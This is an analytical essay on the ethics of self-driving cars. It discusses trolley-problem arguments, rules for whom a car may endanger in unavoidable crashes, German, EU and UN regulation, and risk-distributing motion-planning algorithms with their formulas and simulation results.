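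The Moral Difference Argument is based on features that trolley cases leave out, such as fault or the special duty a carmaker may owe its passengers. Keeling replies that no set of imagined cases could give the whole truth about crashes, and that a feature "is either morally relevant or it is not", regardless of what else matters. This reply is too quick, because one feature can change how much another matters. The difference between killing and letting die might matter a lot when everyone is innocent, but much less when one person caused the danger on purpose.

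He does better against the version of the argument that relies on risk. In the standard theory of decisions under risk, the expected utility of an action is

Σ cr(ωᵢ) · u(xᵢ)

Here each ωᵢ is a possible state of the world, cr(ωᵢ) is the probability the car's software assigns to it, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of the action's outcome in that state. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough that u can differ between killing a pedestrian and allowing one to die. Trolley cases are relevant only to u. They help people decide what utility is, which they must do before any calculation.

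Suppose, using invented numbers, that if the car brakes, the motorcyclist will survive but has a 60% chance of killing two pedestrians, and that if the car rams him, he will certainly die. If every death counts as 1, the expected harm is 1.2 from braking and 1 from ramming, so the car rams him. If a death that the car causes counts three times as much as one that it allows, the harm from ramming rises to 3 and the car brakes. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the car's choice depends on a moral judgement of the kind that trolley cases are used to study.

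This is Keeling's strongest reply, because it identifies where in a planner a verdict about trolleys would go. However, someone may conclude from trolley cases that killing is worse than letting die, but not that it is three times worse, and if it is only 1.1 times worse, the car in the example still rams the motorcyclist. The formula also suits some moral theories better than others. If killing an innocent person is always forbidden, designers need to know how likely a death must be before the ban applies, since every journey carries some chance of one. They cannot work out that threshold from cases with certain outcomes, which is awkward because Foot, Thomson and Kamm used such cases mainly to defend duties and rights.

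Keeling calls Himmelreich's point about trained networks the Impossible Deliberation Argument, and he concedes part of it. Some philosophers have designed algorithms that take a description of a crash and return the permitted actions. Derek Leben, for example, proposed choosing the action that gives the person in most danger the best chance of survival. A real car lacks information about everyone's chances, or even about how many people the crash will involve, and a network trained on data may have no component where such a rule could be added.

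Keeling therefore argues that trolley cases could instead help engineers and philosophers agree on what makes a car's behaviour right, even if the cases supply no code. Utilitarians often make a similar distinction between what makes an action right and the method people should use to decide, because someone who is simply kind and grateful may do more good than someone who calculates utilities all day. Keeling's argument is convincing, and it applies to trained networks too. Hübner and White (2018) point out in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that every car will react somehow in an unavoidable crash, whether or not anyone programmed the reaction explicitly. People need a standard for judging that reaction, although engineers would still have to work out how to make a network meet it.

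Himmelreich's Wrong Question Argument is that society needs a political compromise, not a moral answer. Keeling replies that moral arguments also lie behind the laws against theft and murder, which the public accepts. He adds that a society might agree on immoral principles, so agreement is not enough for a good answer. Both points are fair, but this is the weakest of his replies. Almost everybody thinks murder is wrong, whereas Thomson reversed her own verdict on the bystander case after decades of work on it. Keeling also spends much of the reply attacking the idea that a formula should combine everyone's preferences into one ranking, but Nyholm reads Himmelreich as wanting something closer to democratic deliberation.

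### The industry's answer

People who build the cars tend to be more dismissive of the question. In 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer at X, the research division of Google's parent company, said that his team had met nothing close to a trolley case in millions of automated miles. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) reported the engineers' view that if a car ever faced one, somebody had already made a mistake. In August 2026 David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, called the dilemma a myth. *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, an article on the French motoring site Caradisiac, summarised his view as being that a self-driving car could not, in theory, end up unable to prevent an accident, and added a sceptical "Vraiment ?" ("Really?").

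Taken literally, Twohig's claim is false. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police (IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). The cars still crashed, and no software can stop another driver from running into a stationary car. It is much more plausible that a well-designed car will hardly ever have to choose between victims.

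Chatham's point about earlier mistakes has a counterpart in philosophy. When the novelist Dorothy Allison heard a puzzle about whether a single lifeboat should go to five people or to one, she refused to answer and asked why nobody had provided more lifeboats. Carmakers can often prevent such dilemmas, for instance by making a car slow down wherever a child might run out. However, the mistake may be someone else's, as when the bus swerves on the bridge and the self-driving car has to respond despite having done nothing wrong.

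Even if trolley cases are very rare, many could still happen each year. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* reports a calculation by Samuel Schwartz, based on an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a trolley case arose only once in 12 billion miles, there would still be about 1,000 a year. That rate is only illustrative, but at that rate Waymo's cars would have had about a 2% chance of meeting even one case in 270 million driverless miles, so the industry's experience so far proves little. Still, more than a million people die on the world's roads every year, so engineers are right to concentrate on preventing ordinary crashes.

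How often trolley cases occur also depends on how they are defined. If the outcomes must be certain, trolley cases practically never occur. Freewheeling uses a looser definition, which requires only a choice between actions that all foreseeably lead to harm. Such situations are much easier to imagine on a real road.

Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid the subject. At the 2016 Paris motor show, Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes said the company's self-driving cars would put the people inside first. After an outcry, he said his words had been taken out of context and that Mercedes had not decided. It is safer for a company to call the dilemma unrealistic than to answer it, but the engineers may still be right about how rare it is.

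### What trolley cases can settle

Trolley cases are most useful for exposing bad principles. An imagined crash in which sparing the passenger a bruise would kill a pedestrian is enough to refute the rule that a car must always protect its passengers, even if no such crash ever happens. The motorcyclist case similarly undermines the rule that a car should always minimise deaths. This use of trolley cases also answers the scholar Nassim JafariNaimi's complaint that the comparison with trolleys reduces ethics to numbers. Surveys that ask the public to choose between groups of victims may encourage that, but Foot's surgeon case is an argument against deciding by numbers alone.

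Trolley cases are much less useful for deciding what rule a car should follow. They can suggest that killing, fault or a duty to passengers should count, but they cannot supply exact weights or probabilities, or show that the public will accept the result. Nyholm, who at first criticised the comparison between trolley cases and real crashes, now recommends it as one of several methods, which include legal reasoning. He argues that even when a trolley case doesn't fit, working out why can reveal what matters in a real crash.

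Trolley problems don't apply to most of what a self-driving car does. Uber's engineers did not need a theory of the difference between killing and letting die to see that a one-second delay in braking was dangerous. The trade-off behind that delay comes up on every journey and usually doesn't lead to a crash.

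## Whom may a car endanger when a crash cannot be avoided?

Philosophers and lawyers have proposed very different rules for unavoidable crashes, as a single case shows. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2021) added invented probabilities to Nyholm and Smids's case of the lorry and the car with five passengers. If the car stays on course, its software estimates a 90% chance of a collision, which would give each passenger a 40% chance of dying. If the car swerves onto the pavement, it has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian, who would then have a 10% chance of dying. Each passenger therefore faces a 36% risk of death if the car stays on course, and the pedestrian faces a 1% risk if it swerves.

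### Least expected harm

The simplest rule is to pick the option with the least expected harm. Staying on course means 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 expected deaths and swerving means 0.01, so the car swerves. Over many crashes this rule should save the most lives, and nobody knows in advance which side of a crash they will be on. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, uses Rawls's original position to argue that people could therefore accept a rule that protects the larger group. He also argues from the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to protect life, that a state that required cars to choose at random, or never to change course, would let more people die than necessary. Even so, he thinks the Convention probably neither requires nor forbids the rule.

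However, the rule lets some people's behaviour put others in danger. In a case Lawlor calls Follow the Leader, seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One runs, correctly judging that she can get past the near lane before a car arrives. Five follow her too late, and the seventh stays on the pavement. The car cannot stop in time. It can brake and hit the five, swerve into the other lane and hit the first runner, or mount the pavement and hit the seventh person. If only the number of casualties matters, either swerve is better than braking, and the two swerves are equally good. Yet the first runner would have been safe if nobody had followed her, and most people would be appalled if the car hit the person on the pavement.

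The rule can also penalise people for taking precautions. If a car had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would hit the one wearing a helmet, because she is more likely to survive.

### The people inside first

Christoph von Hugo said in 2016 that Mercedes would put passengers first, a remark he later took back. He reasoned that if a car can definitely save one person, it should save that person, and that the people it can most reliably save are its passengers. A swerve to spare a pedestrian might fail or hit somebody else.

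This is a good reason to take probabilities into account, but the least-harm rule already does that. Priority for passengers also gives their lives more weight. If a passenger's life counted ten times as much as a pedestrian's, the car would impose a 9% risk of death on a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 1% risk. The pedestrian gains nothing from the journey and has no steel shell or airbag. Kirchmair objects that such a policy puts a price on decisions about life and death, since people could buy protection that puts others at greater risk.

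### Those who obeyed the rules

Kamm and Kauppinen argue that reckless people may fairly bear more of the risk they create. If so, a car could give more protection to people who obeyed the traffic rules. This explains why it should not hit the person on the pavement in Follow the Leader.

However, a car would have great difficulty applying the rule. Lawlor points out that software could hardly tell two pedestrians blown into the road by a freak wind from people who had stepped out carelessly or been pushed. It would also have to recognise young children, whom few people would blame. Better sensors would not solve every case. Suppose a motorcyclist with a passenger jumps a red light, and a car can either brake and hit the motorbike or swerve and hit a cyclist in the cycle lane. The motorcyclist is at fault but her passenger is not, and the car cannot hit one without the other. The rule may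 also be disproportionate, because no court would impose a death sentence for crossing a road carelessly, which is at most a minor offence.

### Lawlor's rule against swerving

Lawlor proposes that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path if this would put anyone else at risk. It should brake, and it may swerve if the way is clear. He reaches this rule by comparing Follow the Leader with a trolley that can turn onto either of two side tracks, with one person on each. Anybody who would turn the trolley to the right has no reason to refuse to turn it to the left. On the road, though, mounting the pavement seems much worse than changing lanes. Lawlor explains this by calling pavements, crossings and traffic islands "safe spaces", which cars must not enter if that would endanger someone. More broadly, he thinks people are in a safe space unless they are somewhere they should not be,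 so the first runner is protected too.

A car can apply this rule without judging blame. It mainly needs to locate its lane and the pavement, and it stays off the pavement even when the people in the road were blown there by the wind.

Lawlor also counts the car itself as a safe space. If five pedestrians run out on a mountain road, the car should brake but not drive off the cliff to save them. This rule does not give passengers priority, because it also forbids the car to save its five passengers from the lorry by endangering one pedestrian. Safe spaces limit what a car may do without obliging it to keep everyone in them safe, so it need not drive in front of another vehicle that is heading for the pavement.

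The lorry is also the hardest case for Lawlor, because his rule accepts 1.8 expected deaths to avoid 0.01. He replies that a 1% risk of death is far from negligible. He compares the car to a surgeon who could save five patients by performing a procedure on a healthy man without his consent, with a 1% chance of killing him. The surgeon clearly may not do it. But the surgeon would be using the man's body to save the others. The car would not be using the pedestrian, since its swerve would work just as well if the pavement were empty. Lawlor admits that the cases differ and leaves it to his opponents to show that the differences matter. This difference does seem to matter, because it is much like the one between turning a trolley and pushing a stranger in front of it.

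Lawlor allows a car to impose negligible risks but does not say how small they must be. The car would stay in front of the lorry if the limit were one in 10,000, but would swerve if it were one in 50.

Some critics will call the rule irrational, because everyone's average chance of survival would be higher if cars always minimised deaths. Lawlor answers that some people can be worse off even when the average improves. Cautious pedestrians might be safer if cars kept to their lanes, because their safety would then depend mostly on their own behaviour, and this might encourage others to be careful. He does not claim to know that the roads would be safer overall. His answer is more convincing for pedestrians than for the car's passengers, who can do nothing about the lorry.

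### Helping whoever is in most danger

In 2017, Derek Leben published an algorithm based on Rawls. The software estimates each person's chance of survival under each possible action, finds the lowest chance for each action, and picks the action whose lowest chance is highest. This is the maximin rule, which Rawls thought people in the original position would use to choose the basic principles of their society. In the lorry case, the lowest chance of survival is 64% if the car stays and 99% if it swerves, so the car swerves.

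Maximin is attractive because it keeps a car from putting nearly all the danger on one person. Suppose one manoeuvre gives a pedestrian a 10% chance of survival and leaves five passengers unhurt, while another leaves the pedestrian unhurt and gives each passenger an 80% chance of survival. The first has 0.9 expected deaths and the second has 1.0, so a car following the least-harm rule would choose the first. A car following maximin would choose the second, and many people would agree that five people should share a moderate danger if one person would otherwise almost certainly die.

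With other numbers, the maximin rule looks absurd. Suppose option A gives one person a 1% chance of survival and five people a 99% chance, while option B gives all six a 2% chance. Maximin selects B because the lowest chance of survival is 2% under B and 1% under A, even though B raises one person's chance by only one percentage point and lowers each of the other five's by 97. The expected number of deaths is 0.99 + 5 × 0.01 = 1.04 under A and 6 × 0.98 = 5.88 under B.

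Keeling objected in 2018 that Leben's algorithm gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off, and this example supports him. The original position does not justify the algorithm either. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six would have about an 83% chance of surviving under A and a 2% chance under B, and would surely choose A. Rawls thought maximin was reasonable only in special circumstances, such as when people cannot reliably estimate probabilities, but Leben's algorithm depends on such estimates.

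Maximin is meant to stop many small losses from outweighing one large one, so a defender could reply that adding up deaths begs the question. But here the five people have the large losses, so comparing any one of them with the sixth person also favours A. The defender might do better to treat small differences as ties. If the software rounded every chance of survival to the nearest five percentage points, the worst-off person would have a zero chance under both options, and the next person's chance would decide in favour of A. Even with this rounding, maximin would still choose B if all six people had a 15% chance under it, even though 5.1 deaths would be expected.

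### Age, sex and numbers

A car that minimised harm could also count the years of life lost, and would then spare a child before a pensioner. Almost no official body accepts this. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) warns that a system that values lives differently, for instance by age, may discriminate even if nobody intends it to, and that people could challenge it under fundamental rights law. Such a rule would disadvantage the same people in every crash because of an age they cannot change.

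Another reason is practical, since current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, according to Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*. Hölzer is a doctoral candidate in Hamburg and works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz. His article discusses a book by Norbert Paulo and Kirchmair, who propose using human rights as a tie-breaker when moral theories and public opinion give no clear answer. They say the right to equality settles the question of age, on which Kantians reject any distinction between people and utilitarians would favour the young. Hölzer doubts that this adds a new moral reason, because the right may rest on the same ethical reasoning as the theories. He may be correct, but lawmakers also need an answer that people have already agreed to, and a human right can supply one.

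Saving the larger group is different from choosing by personal traits, because the group a person belongs to can change from one crash to the next. A rule that saves five people rather than one gives each of the six the same weight. Most German legal scholars nevertheless reject it as "offsetting" lives against each other, relying on the constitution's guarantee of human dignity. A leading precedent is the Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 ruling that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane with innocent passengers on board, even to save people on the ground, because this would treat the passengers as mere instruments.

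Kirchmair thinks the comparison with the plane is misleading. Shooting it down kills the passengers deliberately and almost certainly, whereas a crash rule usually compares chances of harm. All road users also face a similar danger, unlike the people in a plane and the people in the stadium it is heading for. He adds that the law already counts lives, since it punishes genocide differently from murder, and the law of war weighs civilian deaths against military advantage. Genocide is a poor example, because it is distinguished by the intent to destroy a group and not by the number of victims.

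His point about shared danger is only roughly true. Someone who usually walks alone will seldom be in the larger group, while people in a full car always travel as a group. Saving the larger number would therefore move some danger from people in cars to lone pedestrians, even though the rule ignores who they are.

### What the law requires

German lawyers discussed unavoidable crashes long before self-driving cars existed. In 1915 Josef Kohler imagined a driver who could not stop and could only choose whom to hit, and he thought the law should certainly not punish the driver. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport minister warned that excusing a choice someone made in an emergency is different from programming that choice in advance. It held that no way of programming a genuine choice between one life and another is beyond ethical question.

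The commission's rules, as Kirchmair describes them, put human life above animals and property, and strictly prohibit distinctions by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The members could not agree on a consistent explanation of how the number of victims should matter. They prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". They argued that such programming would be in everyone's interest before anyone knew who would be hit, provided that it reduced the risk to every road user equally. That condition is hard to meet if minimising the number of injuries favours cars with more occupants. They also said that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. They refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but left room for minimising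 harm when several lives are already in immediate danger.

Germany's parliament turned only part of this into law. Since 2021, section 1e of the Road Traffic Act has required a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system with three properties:

- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority.
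- If a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, it must not weight people by personal characteristics.

The act does not define "personal characteristics". Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, point out that this leaves open whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from someone who obeys the law. They think it plausible that the act is also against deciding by the number of people at risk, but want a clear statement on this. Kirchmair reads the act as not addressing numbers.

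A 2022 German decree contains what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule". When a car can protect its occupants only by endangering other people, it must not give protecting those people lower priority than protecting the occupants. A car that gives everyone equal weight would comply, so the rule does not require a car to sacrifice its passengers.

The European Union has similar rules for approving fully automated vehicles. They forbid weighting people by personal characteristics or ranking people outside the car below those inside. These provisions remain in the consolidated text of March 2026. The same text says that cars should take account of road users' vulnerability. This is hard to separate from personal characteristics, because vulnerability can depend on a person's age and frailty as well as on whether they are cycling or driving.

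In 2023, Kirchmair found no federal or state rule in the United States on whom a car may endanger in an unavoidable crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles under which self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but the act itself has no rule on how a car should choose between victims.

The most specific rule is United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself while a person stays ready to take over. Hölzer lists its three conditions for steering to avoid a collision. The manoeuvre must be at least as safe as braking, both for the occupants and for other road users. It must not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path, and it must not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably hard. The second condition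 rules out steering into one person to save five, so the regulation is closer to Lawlor's rule than to least expected harm.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the regulation relies on a "safety case", in which the manufacturer must show that its system is acceptably safe. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, lists it as UN Regulation No. 185 and records that a workshop on interpreting and applying it first met in October 2026.

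### Braking as the default

Hölzer argues that braking should be the default response in every crash scenario. A swerve is justified only if the software can reliably estimate the extra danger to others, including people it has not detected and drivers whose reactions it cannot predict. A car that leaves the road may also meet uneven ground or obstacles, lose control or roll over. He reads Regulation 157 and the German act as permitting evasive steering only if its outcome is sufficiently foreseeable. He applies the regulation to driverless cars as well, because asking a person to take over moments before a collision would be pointless. He adds that most real dilemmas would probably begin with someone breaking a traffic rule, and a swerve could shift the danger to someone who was following the rules. He would keep braking as the default only until cars can manage these uncertainties.

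Carmakers have an interest in this conclusion, since braking is easier to program and to defend in court than a deliberate swerve. Hölzer states that the views are his own, not those of Mercedes-Benz. The argument is convincing at town speeds, where braking often turns a fatal impact into a survivable one. It is much less convincing in the case of the lorry, because the car's brakes cannot stop the lorry.

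Braking may also have an uncertain or predictably terrible result, so uncertainty about a swerve is not by itself a reason to brake. Even if the software had underestimated the pedestrian's risk by a factor of ten, that risk would be 10%, compared with 36% for each of the five passengers. Braking by default, with an exception for very large differences in risk, would address most of Hölzer's worries, though the exception would need a numerical threshold.

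### Laws without numbers

Leon Sütfeld, Joshua Bronson and Kirchmair argue in *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025) that German and EU law is too vague to guide a car's software. They analyse three traffic scenarios and find that the rules don't account for software that perceives its surroundings incompletely and can predict only probabilities. Manufacturers will have to translate the legal language into numbers if regulators don't.

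The lorry case supports their complaint. One company could program its car to swerve, because this reduces expected harm, treats every life equally and ignores personal characteristics. Another could program its car to brake and stay on course, because the car should not endanger a pedestrian who is not involved. Both could claim to comply with section 1e. Regulation 157 is more concrete. It forbids a manoeuvre that causes a collision, but leaves unclear whether a 10% chance of one is too much.

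Kirchmair had concluded in his earlier article that the law needs to contain numbers. It might, for example, permit a swerve only if nobody outside the car faces more than a stated risk of death and the swerve prevents a danger many times greater. Legislators would then have to announce what chance of killing a bystander they accept, which may be one reason they have not put such numbers into law. Regulators would also have to check how each company calculates the risk. If the limit were 0.2% and a car's software estimated a pedestrian's risk at 0.1% when it was really 1%, the car would swerve and appear to comply with the law.

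## How should a car share out risk in ordinary driving?

Even a self-driving car that never meets an unavoidable crash decides many times a minute how much room to leave, how fast to go and when to give way. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a car driving between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right puts the cyclist in more danger, while moving left puts the car's own passengers in more danger because the lorry is much heavier than the car. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from IEAI, a Munich institute for the ethics of AI, points out that braking and following distance also affect who bears more risk, even if nobody designed them with that in mind.

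### Small risks on a large scale

Himmelreich, the critic of trolley cases, thinks everyday situations like these raise harder questions than crashes do. When he worked as a philosopher with automotive engineers at Stanford, he expected to discuss whether a car should save its passengers or pedestrians. Instead, he recalls in Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, they spent their meetings on how a car should approach a pedestrian crossing, which he had thought was an easy question.

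Sharing out risk is hard because safety conflicts with getting anywhere. A car going faster than walking pace may hit a child who runs out at the last second, but hardly anyone would accept traffic at walking pace. Slowing down sharply can also surprise the driver behind. Himmelreich's other examples include the left turn, which in most countries means crossing oncoming traffic. The car can wait for a long gap and hold up the queue behind it, or take a short one and rely on an oncoming driver to brake.

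Human drivers settle these matters by feel, and one driver's habits affect few people. With software, Himmelreich writes, "Algorithms become policy." If a company shortens the gap in traffic its cars will accept by half a second, all of them will accept the shorter gap at every junction.

Engineers cannot avoid the decision by making cars copy human drivers. Himmelreich cites research in Portland in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white pedestrians, and the black pedestrians waited a third longer. Liability law can also distort the choice. American courts base damages partly on the income a victim would have earned, so a company that based its cars' caution on expected payouts would make them drive more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones.

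### Passing a cyclist

Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist on a two-lane road. Let one unit of risk be one serious injury in 100 million such manoeuvres. (All the numbers are invented.) Under option A, the car passes fairly close, so the cyclist's risk is 4 and the passenger's is 1. Under option B, the car moves further out, nearer to any oncoming traffic, and the risk is 3 for each of them.

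Option A has the lower total risk, 5 against 6. Option B is more equal and also better under maximin, because the person in most danger faces a risk of 3 instead of 4.

Nobody would notice the difference between options A and B on a single journey. But if a fleet overtakes cyclists 100 million times a year, we would expect option A to seriously injure four cyclists and one passenger, and option B to seriously injure three cyclists and three passengers. Option B divides the injuries equally but causes one more each year, so someone who cares only about the total will choose A. But the passenger gets the benefit of overtaking and sits in the heavy vehicle that creates most of the danger, so it seems unfair that the cyclist should bear four fifths of the risk under option A.

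People can bear unequal total risk even when each manoeuvre splits the risk equally. Fifty cars may overtake a woman cycling to work, while a passenger's car may overtake only five cyclists. Under option B, she bears 150 units of risk and the passenger bears 15. A car that plans a few seconds at a time cannot correct this, but its designers could, by making it give cyclists more room than an equal split in a single manoeuvre requires.

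The car could also stay behind the cyclist for 20 seconds until the other lane is completely clear. If this option, C, puts a risk of only 1 on each person, it beats A on all three principles. It also beats B on total risk and maximin and matches it on equality, so the only objection is the delay. Over 100 million manoeuvres, C prevents three of the serious injuries that A would cause but adds about 556,000 hours of waiting, or roughly 21 years for each injury prevented. Principles for sharing risk cannot determine whether this is worth it, because that depends on how much safety people want to give up for mobility.

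### From principles to a formula

Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp released a planner in 2022 and published it in a journal the following year. Later researchers have built on it or challenged it. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* describes how the planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each path creates for every road user nearby, and picks one. It then repeats this at the next time step.

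The risk to a person is p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do. To estimate p, a neural network predicts where each road user will go. It outputs the most likely path, with a bell curve of less likely positions around it. The software combines these predictions with the car's planned positions and the sizes and shapes of the car and the other road user to calculate the probability of a collision at each moment.

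Harm runs from 0, a collision that injures nobody, to 1, the worst possible injury. It depends mainly on Δv, the sudden change in a road user's speed. For road user A in a collision with B,

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. If a car of 1,500 kg travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary pedestrian of 75 kg, her speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The software then calculates

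H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants come from American crash records, with one set for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. H is in effect the probability of a serious injury. The formula leaves out age, sex and property damage.

The planner uses the highest value of p × H along the path as a person's risk. It does not add up the values from successive moments, because the chances of hitting the same person at those moments are not independent.

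The planner then applies a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. It may choose a path above the limit only if no path below it exists. In one illustration, overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the limit, so the car stays behind them. The limit can't be zero, because every path carries some risk and the car would never move.

Among the permitted paths, the planner picks the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, comfort and progress. If every path breaks the limit, or if none is free of collisions, it drops comfort and progress and considers only risk. The risk cost combines four principles:

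- **Total risk:** J_B = ΣRᵢ / n, the average of the risks Rᵢ to the n road users.
- **Equality:** J_E = Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (number of pairs), the average difference in risk between two road users.
- **Maximin:** J_M = (largest Hᵢ)^γ, the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The exponent γ is at least 1 and shrinks this term.
- **Responsibility:** J_R = ΣrᵢRᵢ, where rᵢ is the share of a person's risk that the planner disregards because that person is responsible for it.

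The full formula is

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

In the cyclist example, option A has a J_B of 2.5 and a J_E of 3, and option B has a J_B of 3 and a J_E of 0. The maximin term is nearly the same for both, because hitting the cyclist at a given speed would do the same harm however wide a gap the car had left. If nobody is at fault, the planner therefore chooses A only when w_E is less than a sixth of w_B, so it chooses B when the weights are equal.

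Responsibility has three sources in this planner. A person who breaks a traffic rule gets a higher r, and so does a driver who could have avoided the crash, such as one who runs into the car in front. Motor vehicles also get a small r because of their mass, however well their drivers behave. The designers hoped that assigning responsibility would discourage people from stepping in front of self-driving cars, knowing the cars will stop. The value of r is always below 1, so the car never disregards anyone's safety completely.

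They also say that the car will never try to increase a responsible person's risk for no benefit. This is true only if the responsibility term is an average over the n road users, like the total-risk term, but the printed formula does not divide it by n. With five road users and any r above 0.2, the first and last terms of the printed formula could together reward the car for endangering that person.

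### What the simulations found

The designers ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some written to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle and gave the others equal weight. For comparison, they ran a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which did not consider risk. They looked mainly at the 100 highest risks from each planner, since most risks were close to zero.

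Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one for every group of road users. The ethical planner put its own car at about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but it put other people at much less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in cars, because a collision hurts them more. The ethical planner's advantage was less clear in the crashes that occurred in the simulation, where the two planners did similar harm to others.

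Geisslinger later used an online survey to set the weights. Participants answered nine questions, each offering two ways of distributing risk, and 247 of the responses were usable. The average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. For 81% of participants, some combination of the three principles fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. Most participants were young men, and Germans were heavily overrepresented, so the averages don't represent the general public. With these weights, the planner would still choose option B in the cyclist example, but by a small margin.

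Geisslinger repeated the simulations with the new weights. Compared with the selfish planner, total harm to the car's occupants rose by 0.51 and harm to everyone else fell by 0.84, on the scale where 1 is the worst possible injury to one person. Total harm over the 2,000 scenarios fell by about 2%, which a few different crashes could have reversed. The new weights did slightly more harm overall than minimising total risk alone, 15.21 against 14.90, so fairness increased total harm in the simulation, as it does in the cyclist example.

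The scenarios were much harder than normal traffic. The other road users also followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so some could slowly drive into the back of it. Nobody could therefore test the responsibility term, which depends on what other people could have done. When the journal article appeared, the designers' university said that they had validated the planner only in simulations and would test it on the road in a research vehicle (TUM, 2023).

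### When the principles conflict

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* reports a published objection that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. For example, suppose a pedestrian crosses against a red light. The maximin term gives her priority because she could suffer the worst harm of anyone nearby, but the responsibility term reduces the weight of her risk because she broke a rule.

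*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) cites a related criticism from *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023). The criticism is that such planners lack transparency, because it is unclear how their designers selected the principles, how the software resolves conflicts and how its decisions fit what the law and society expect.

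The conflict alone is not a serious fault, because people's moral principles conflict too, and a formula with weights at least forces designers to state how they resolve the conflict. It is more serious that the designers do not justify the weights, as they admit. They leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a future social consensus.

Equal weights do not give the principles equal influence either, because the maximin term measures harm while the total-risk and equality terms measure risk. Suppose a cyclist has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision that would cause her a harm of 0.5. Her risk is 0.00005, but she adds 0.5 to the maximin term if γ is 1. Unless γ is large, a slightly less harmful but much more likely collision could score better than a remote chance of a worse one. This danger appeared in Geisslinger's simulations, where using the maximin term alone produced the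 highest risks for every group, including some above 0.3 for people outside the car.

### The same encounter from two sides

Leon Tolksdorf and three colleagues object that the 2022 planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. Suppose a self-driving car passes through the blind spot of a slower vehicle and then pulls in front of it. The self-driving car has a precise plan and good sensors, so it calculates a low risk, but the other driver did not see it coming and may brake or swerve. Two people in the same encounter can also face very different injuries, as when a car hits a cyclist.

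In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they therefore calculate two risks for each encounter. One is the risk to the car, given how well the car can predict the other road user. The other is the risk to that road user, given how well he or she can predict the car. Adding up the predicted risks to the car over the next few moments, with a discount for later ones, and averaging over the other road users gives the egoistic cost J_e. The same calculation with the risks to other people gives the altruistic cost J_a. The collective cost is the average of the two:

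J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

The planner minimises one of these costs together with a penalty for straying from its route and target speed.

The researchers tested 683 scenarios: 547 at a T-junction, 71 in merging traffic and 65 recorded on an American highway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic cost function and three times with each of the other two, assuming in turn that other road users were good, moderate or poor at predicting what the car would do.

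In one example, a left turn like Himmelreich's, the egoistic car turned before another vehicle reached the junction, while the collective and altruistic cars stopped to let it pass. In a merging example, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a larger gap behind them when they could not.

Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered every other road user's by 8.4% to 22.3%. Passengers lost almost no time, since the average distance the car covered differed by less than 2% in each type of scenario. The altruistic version did worst overall because it put much more risk on the car without consistently making other people much safer than the collective version did.

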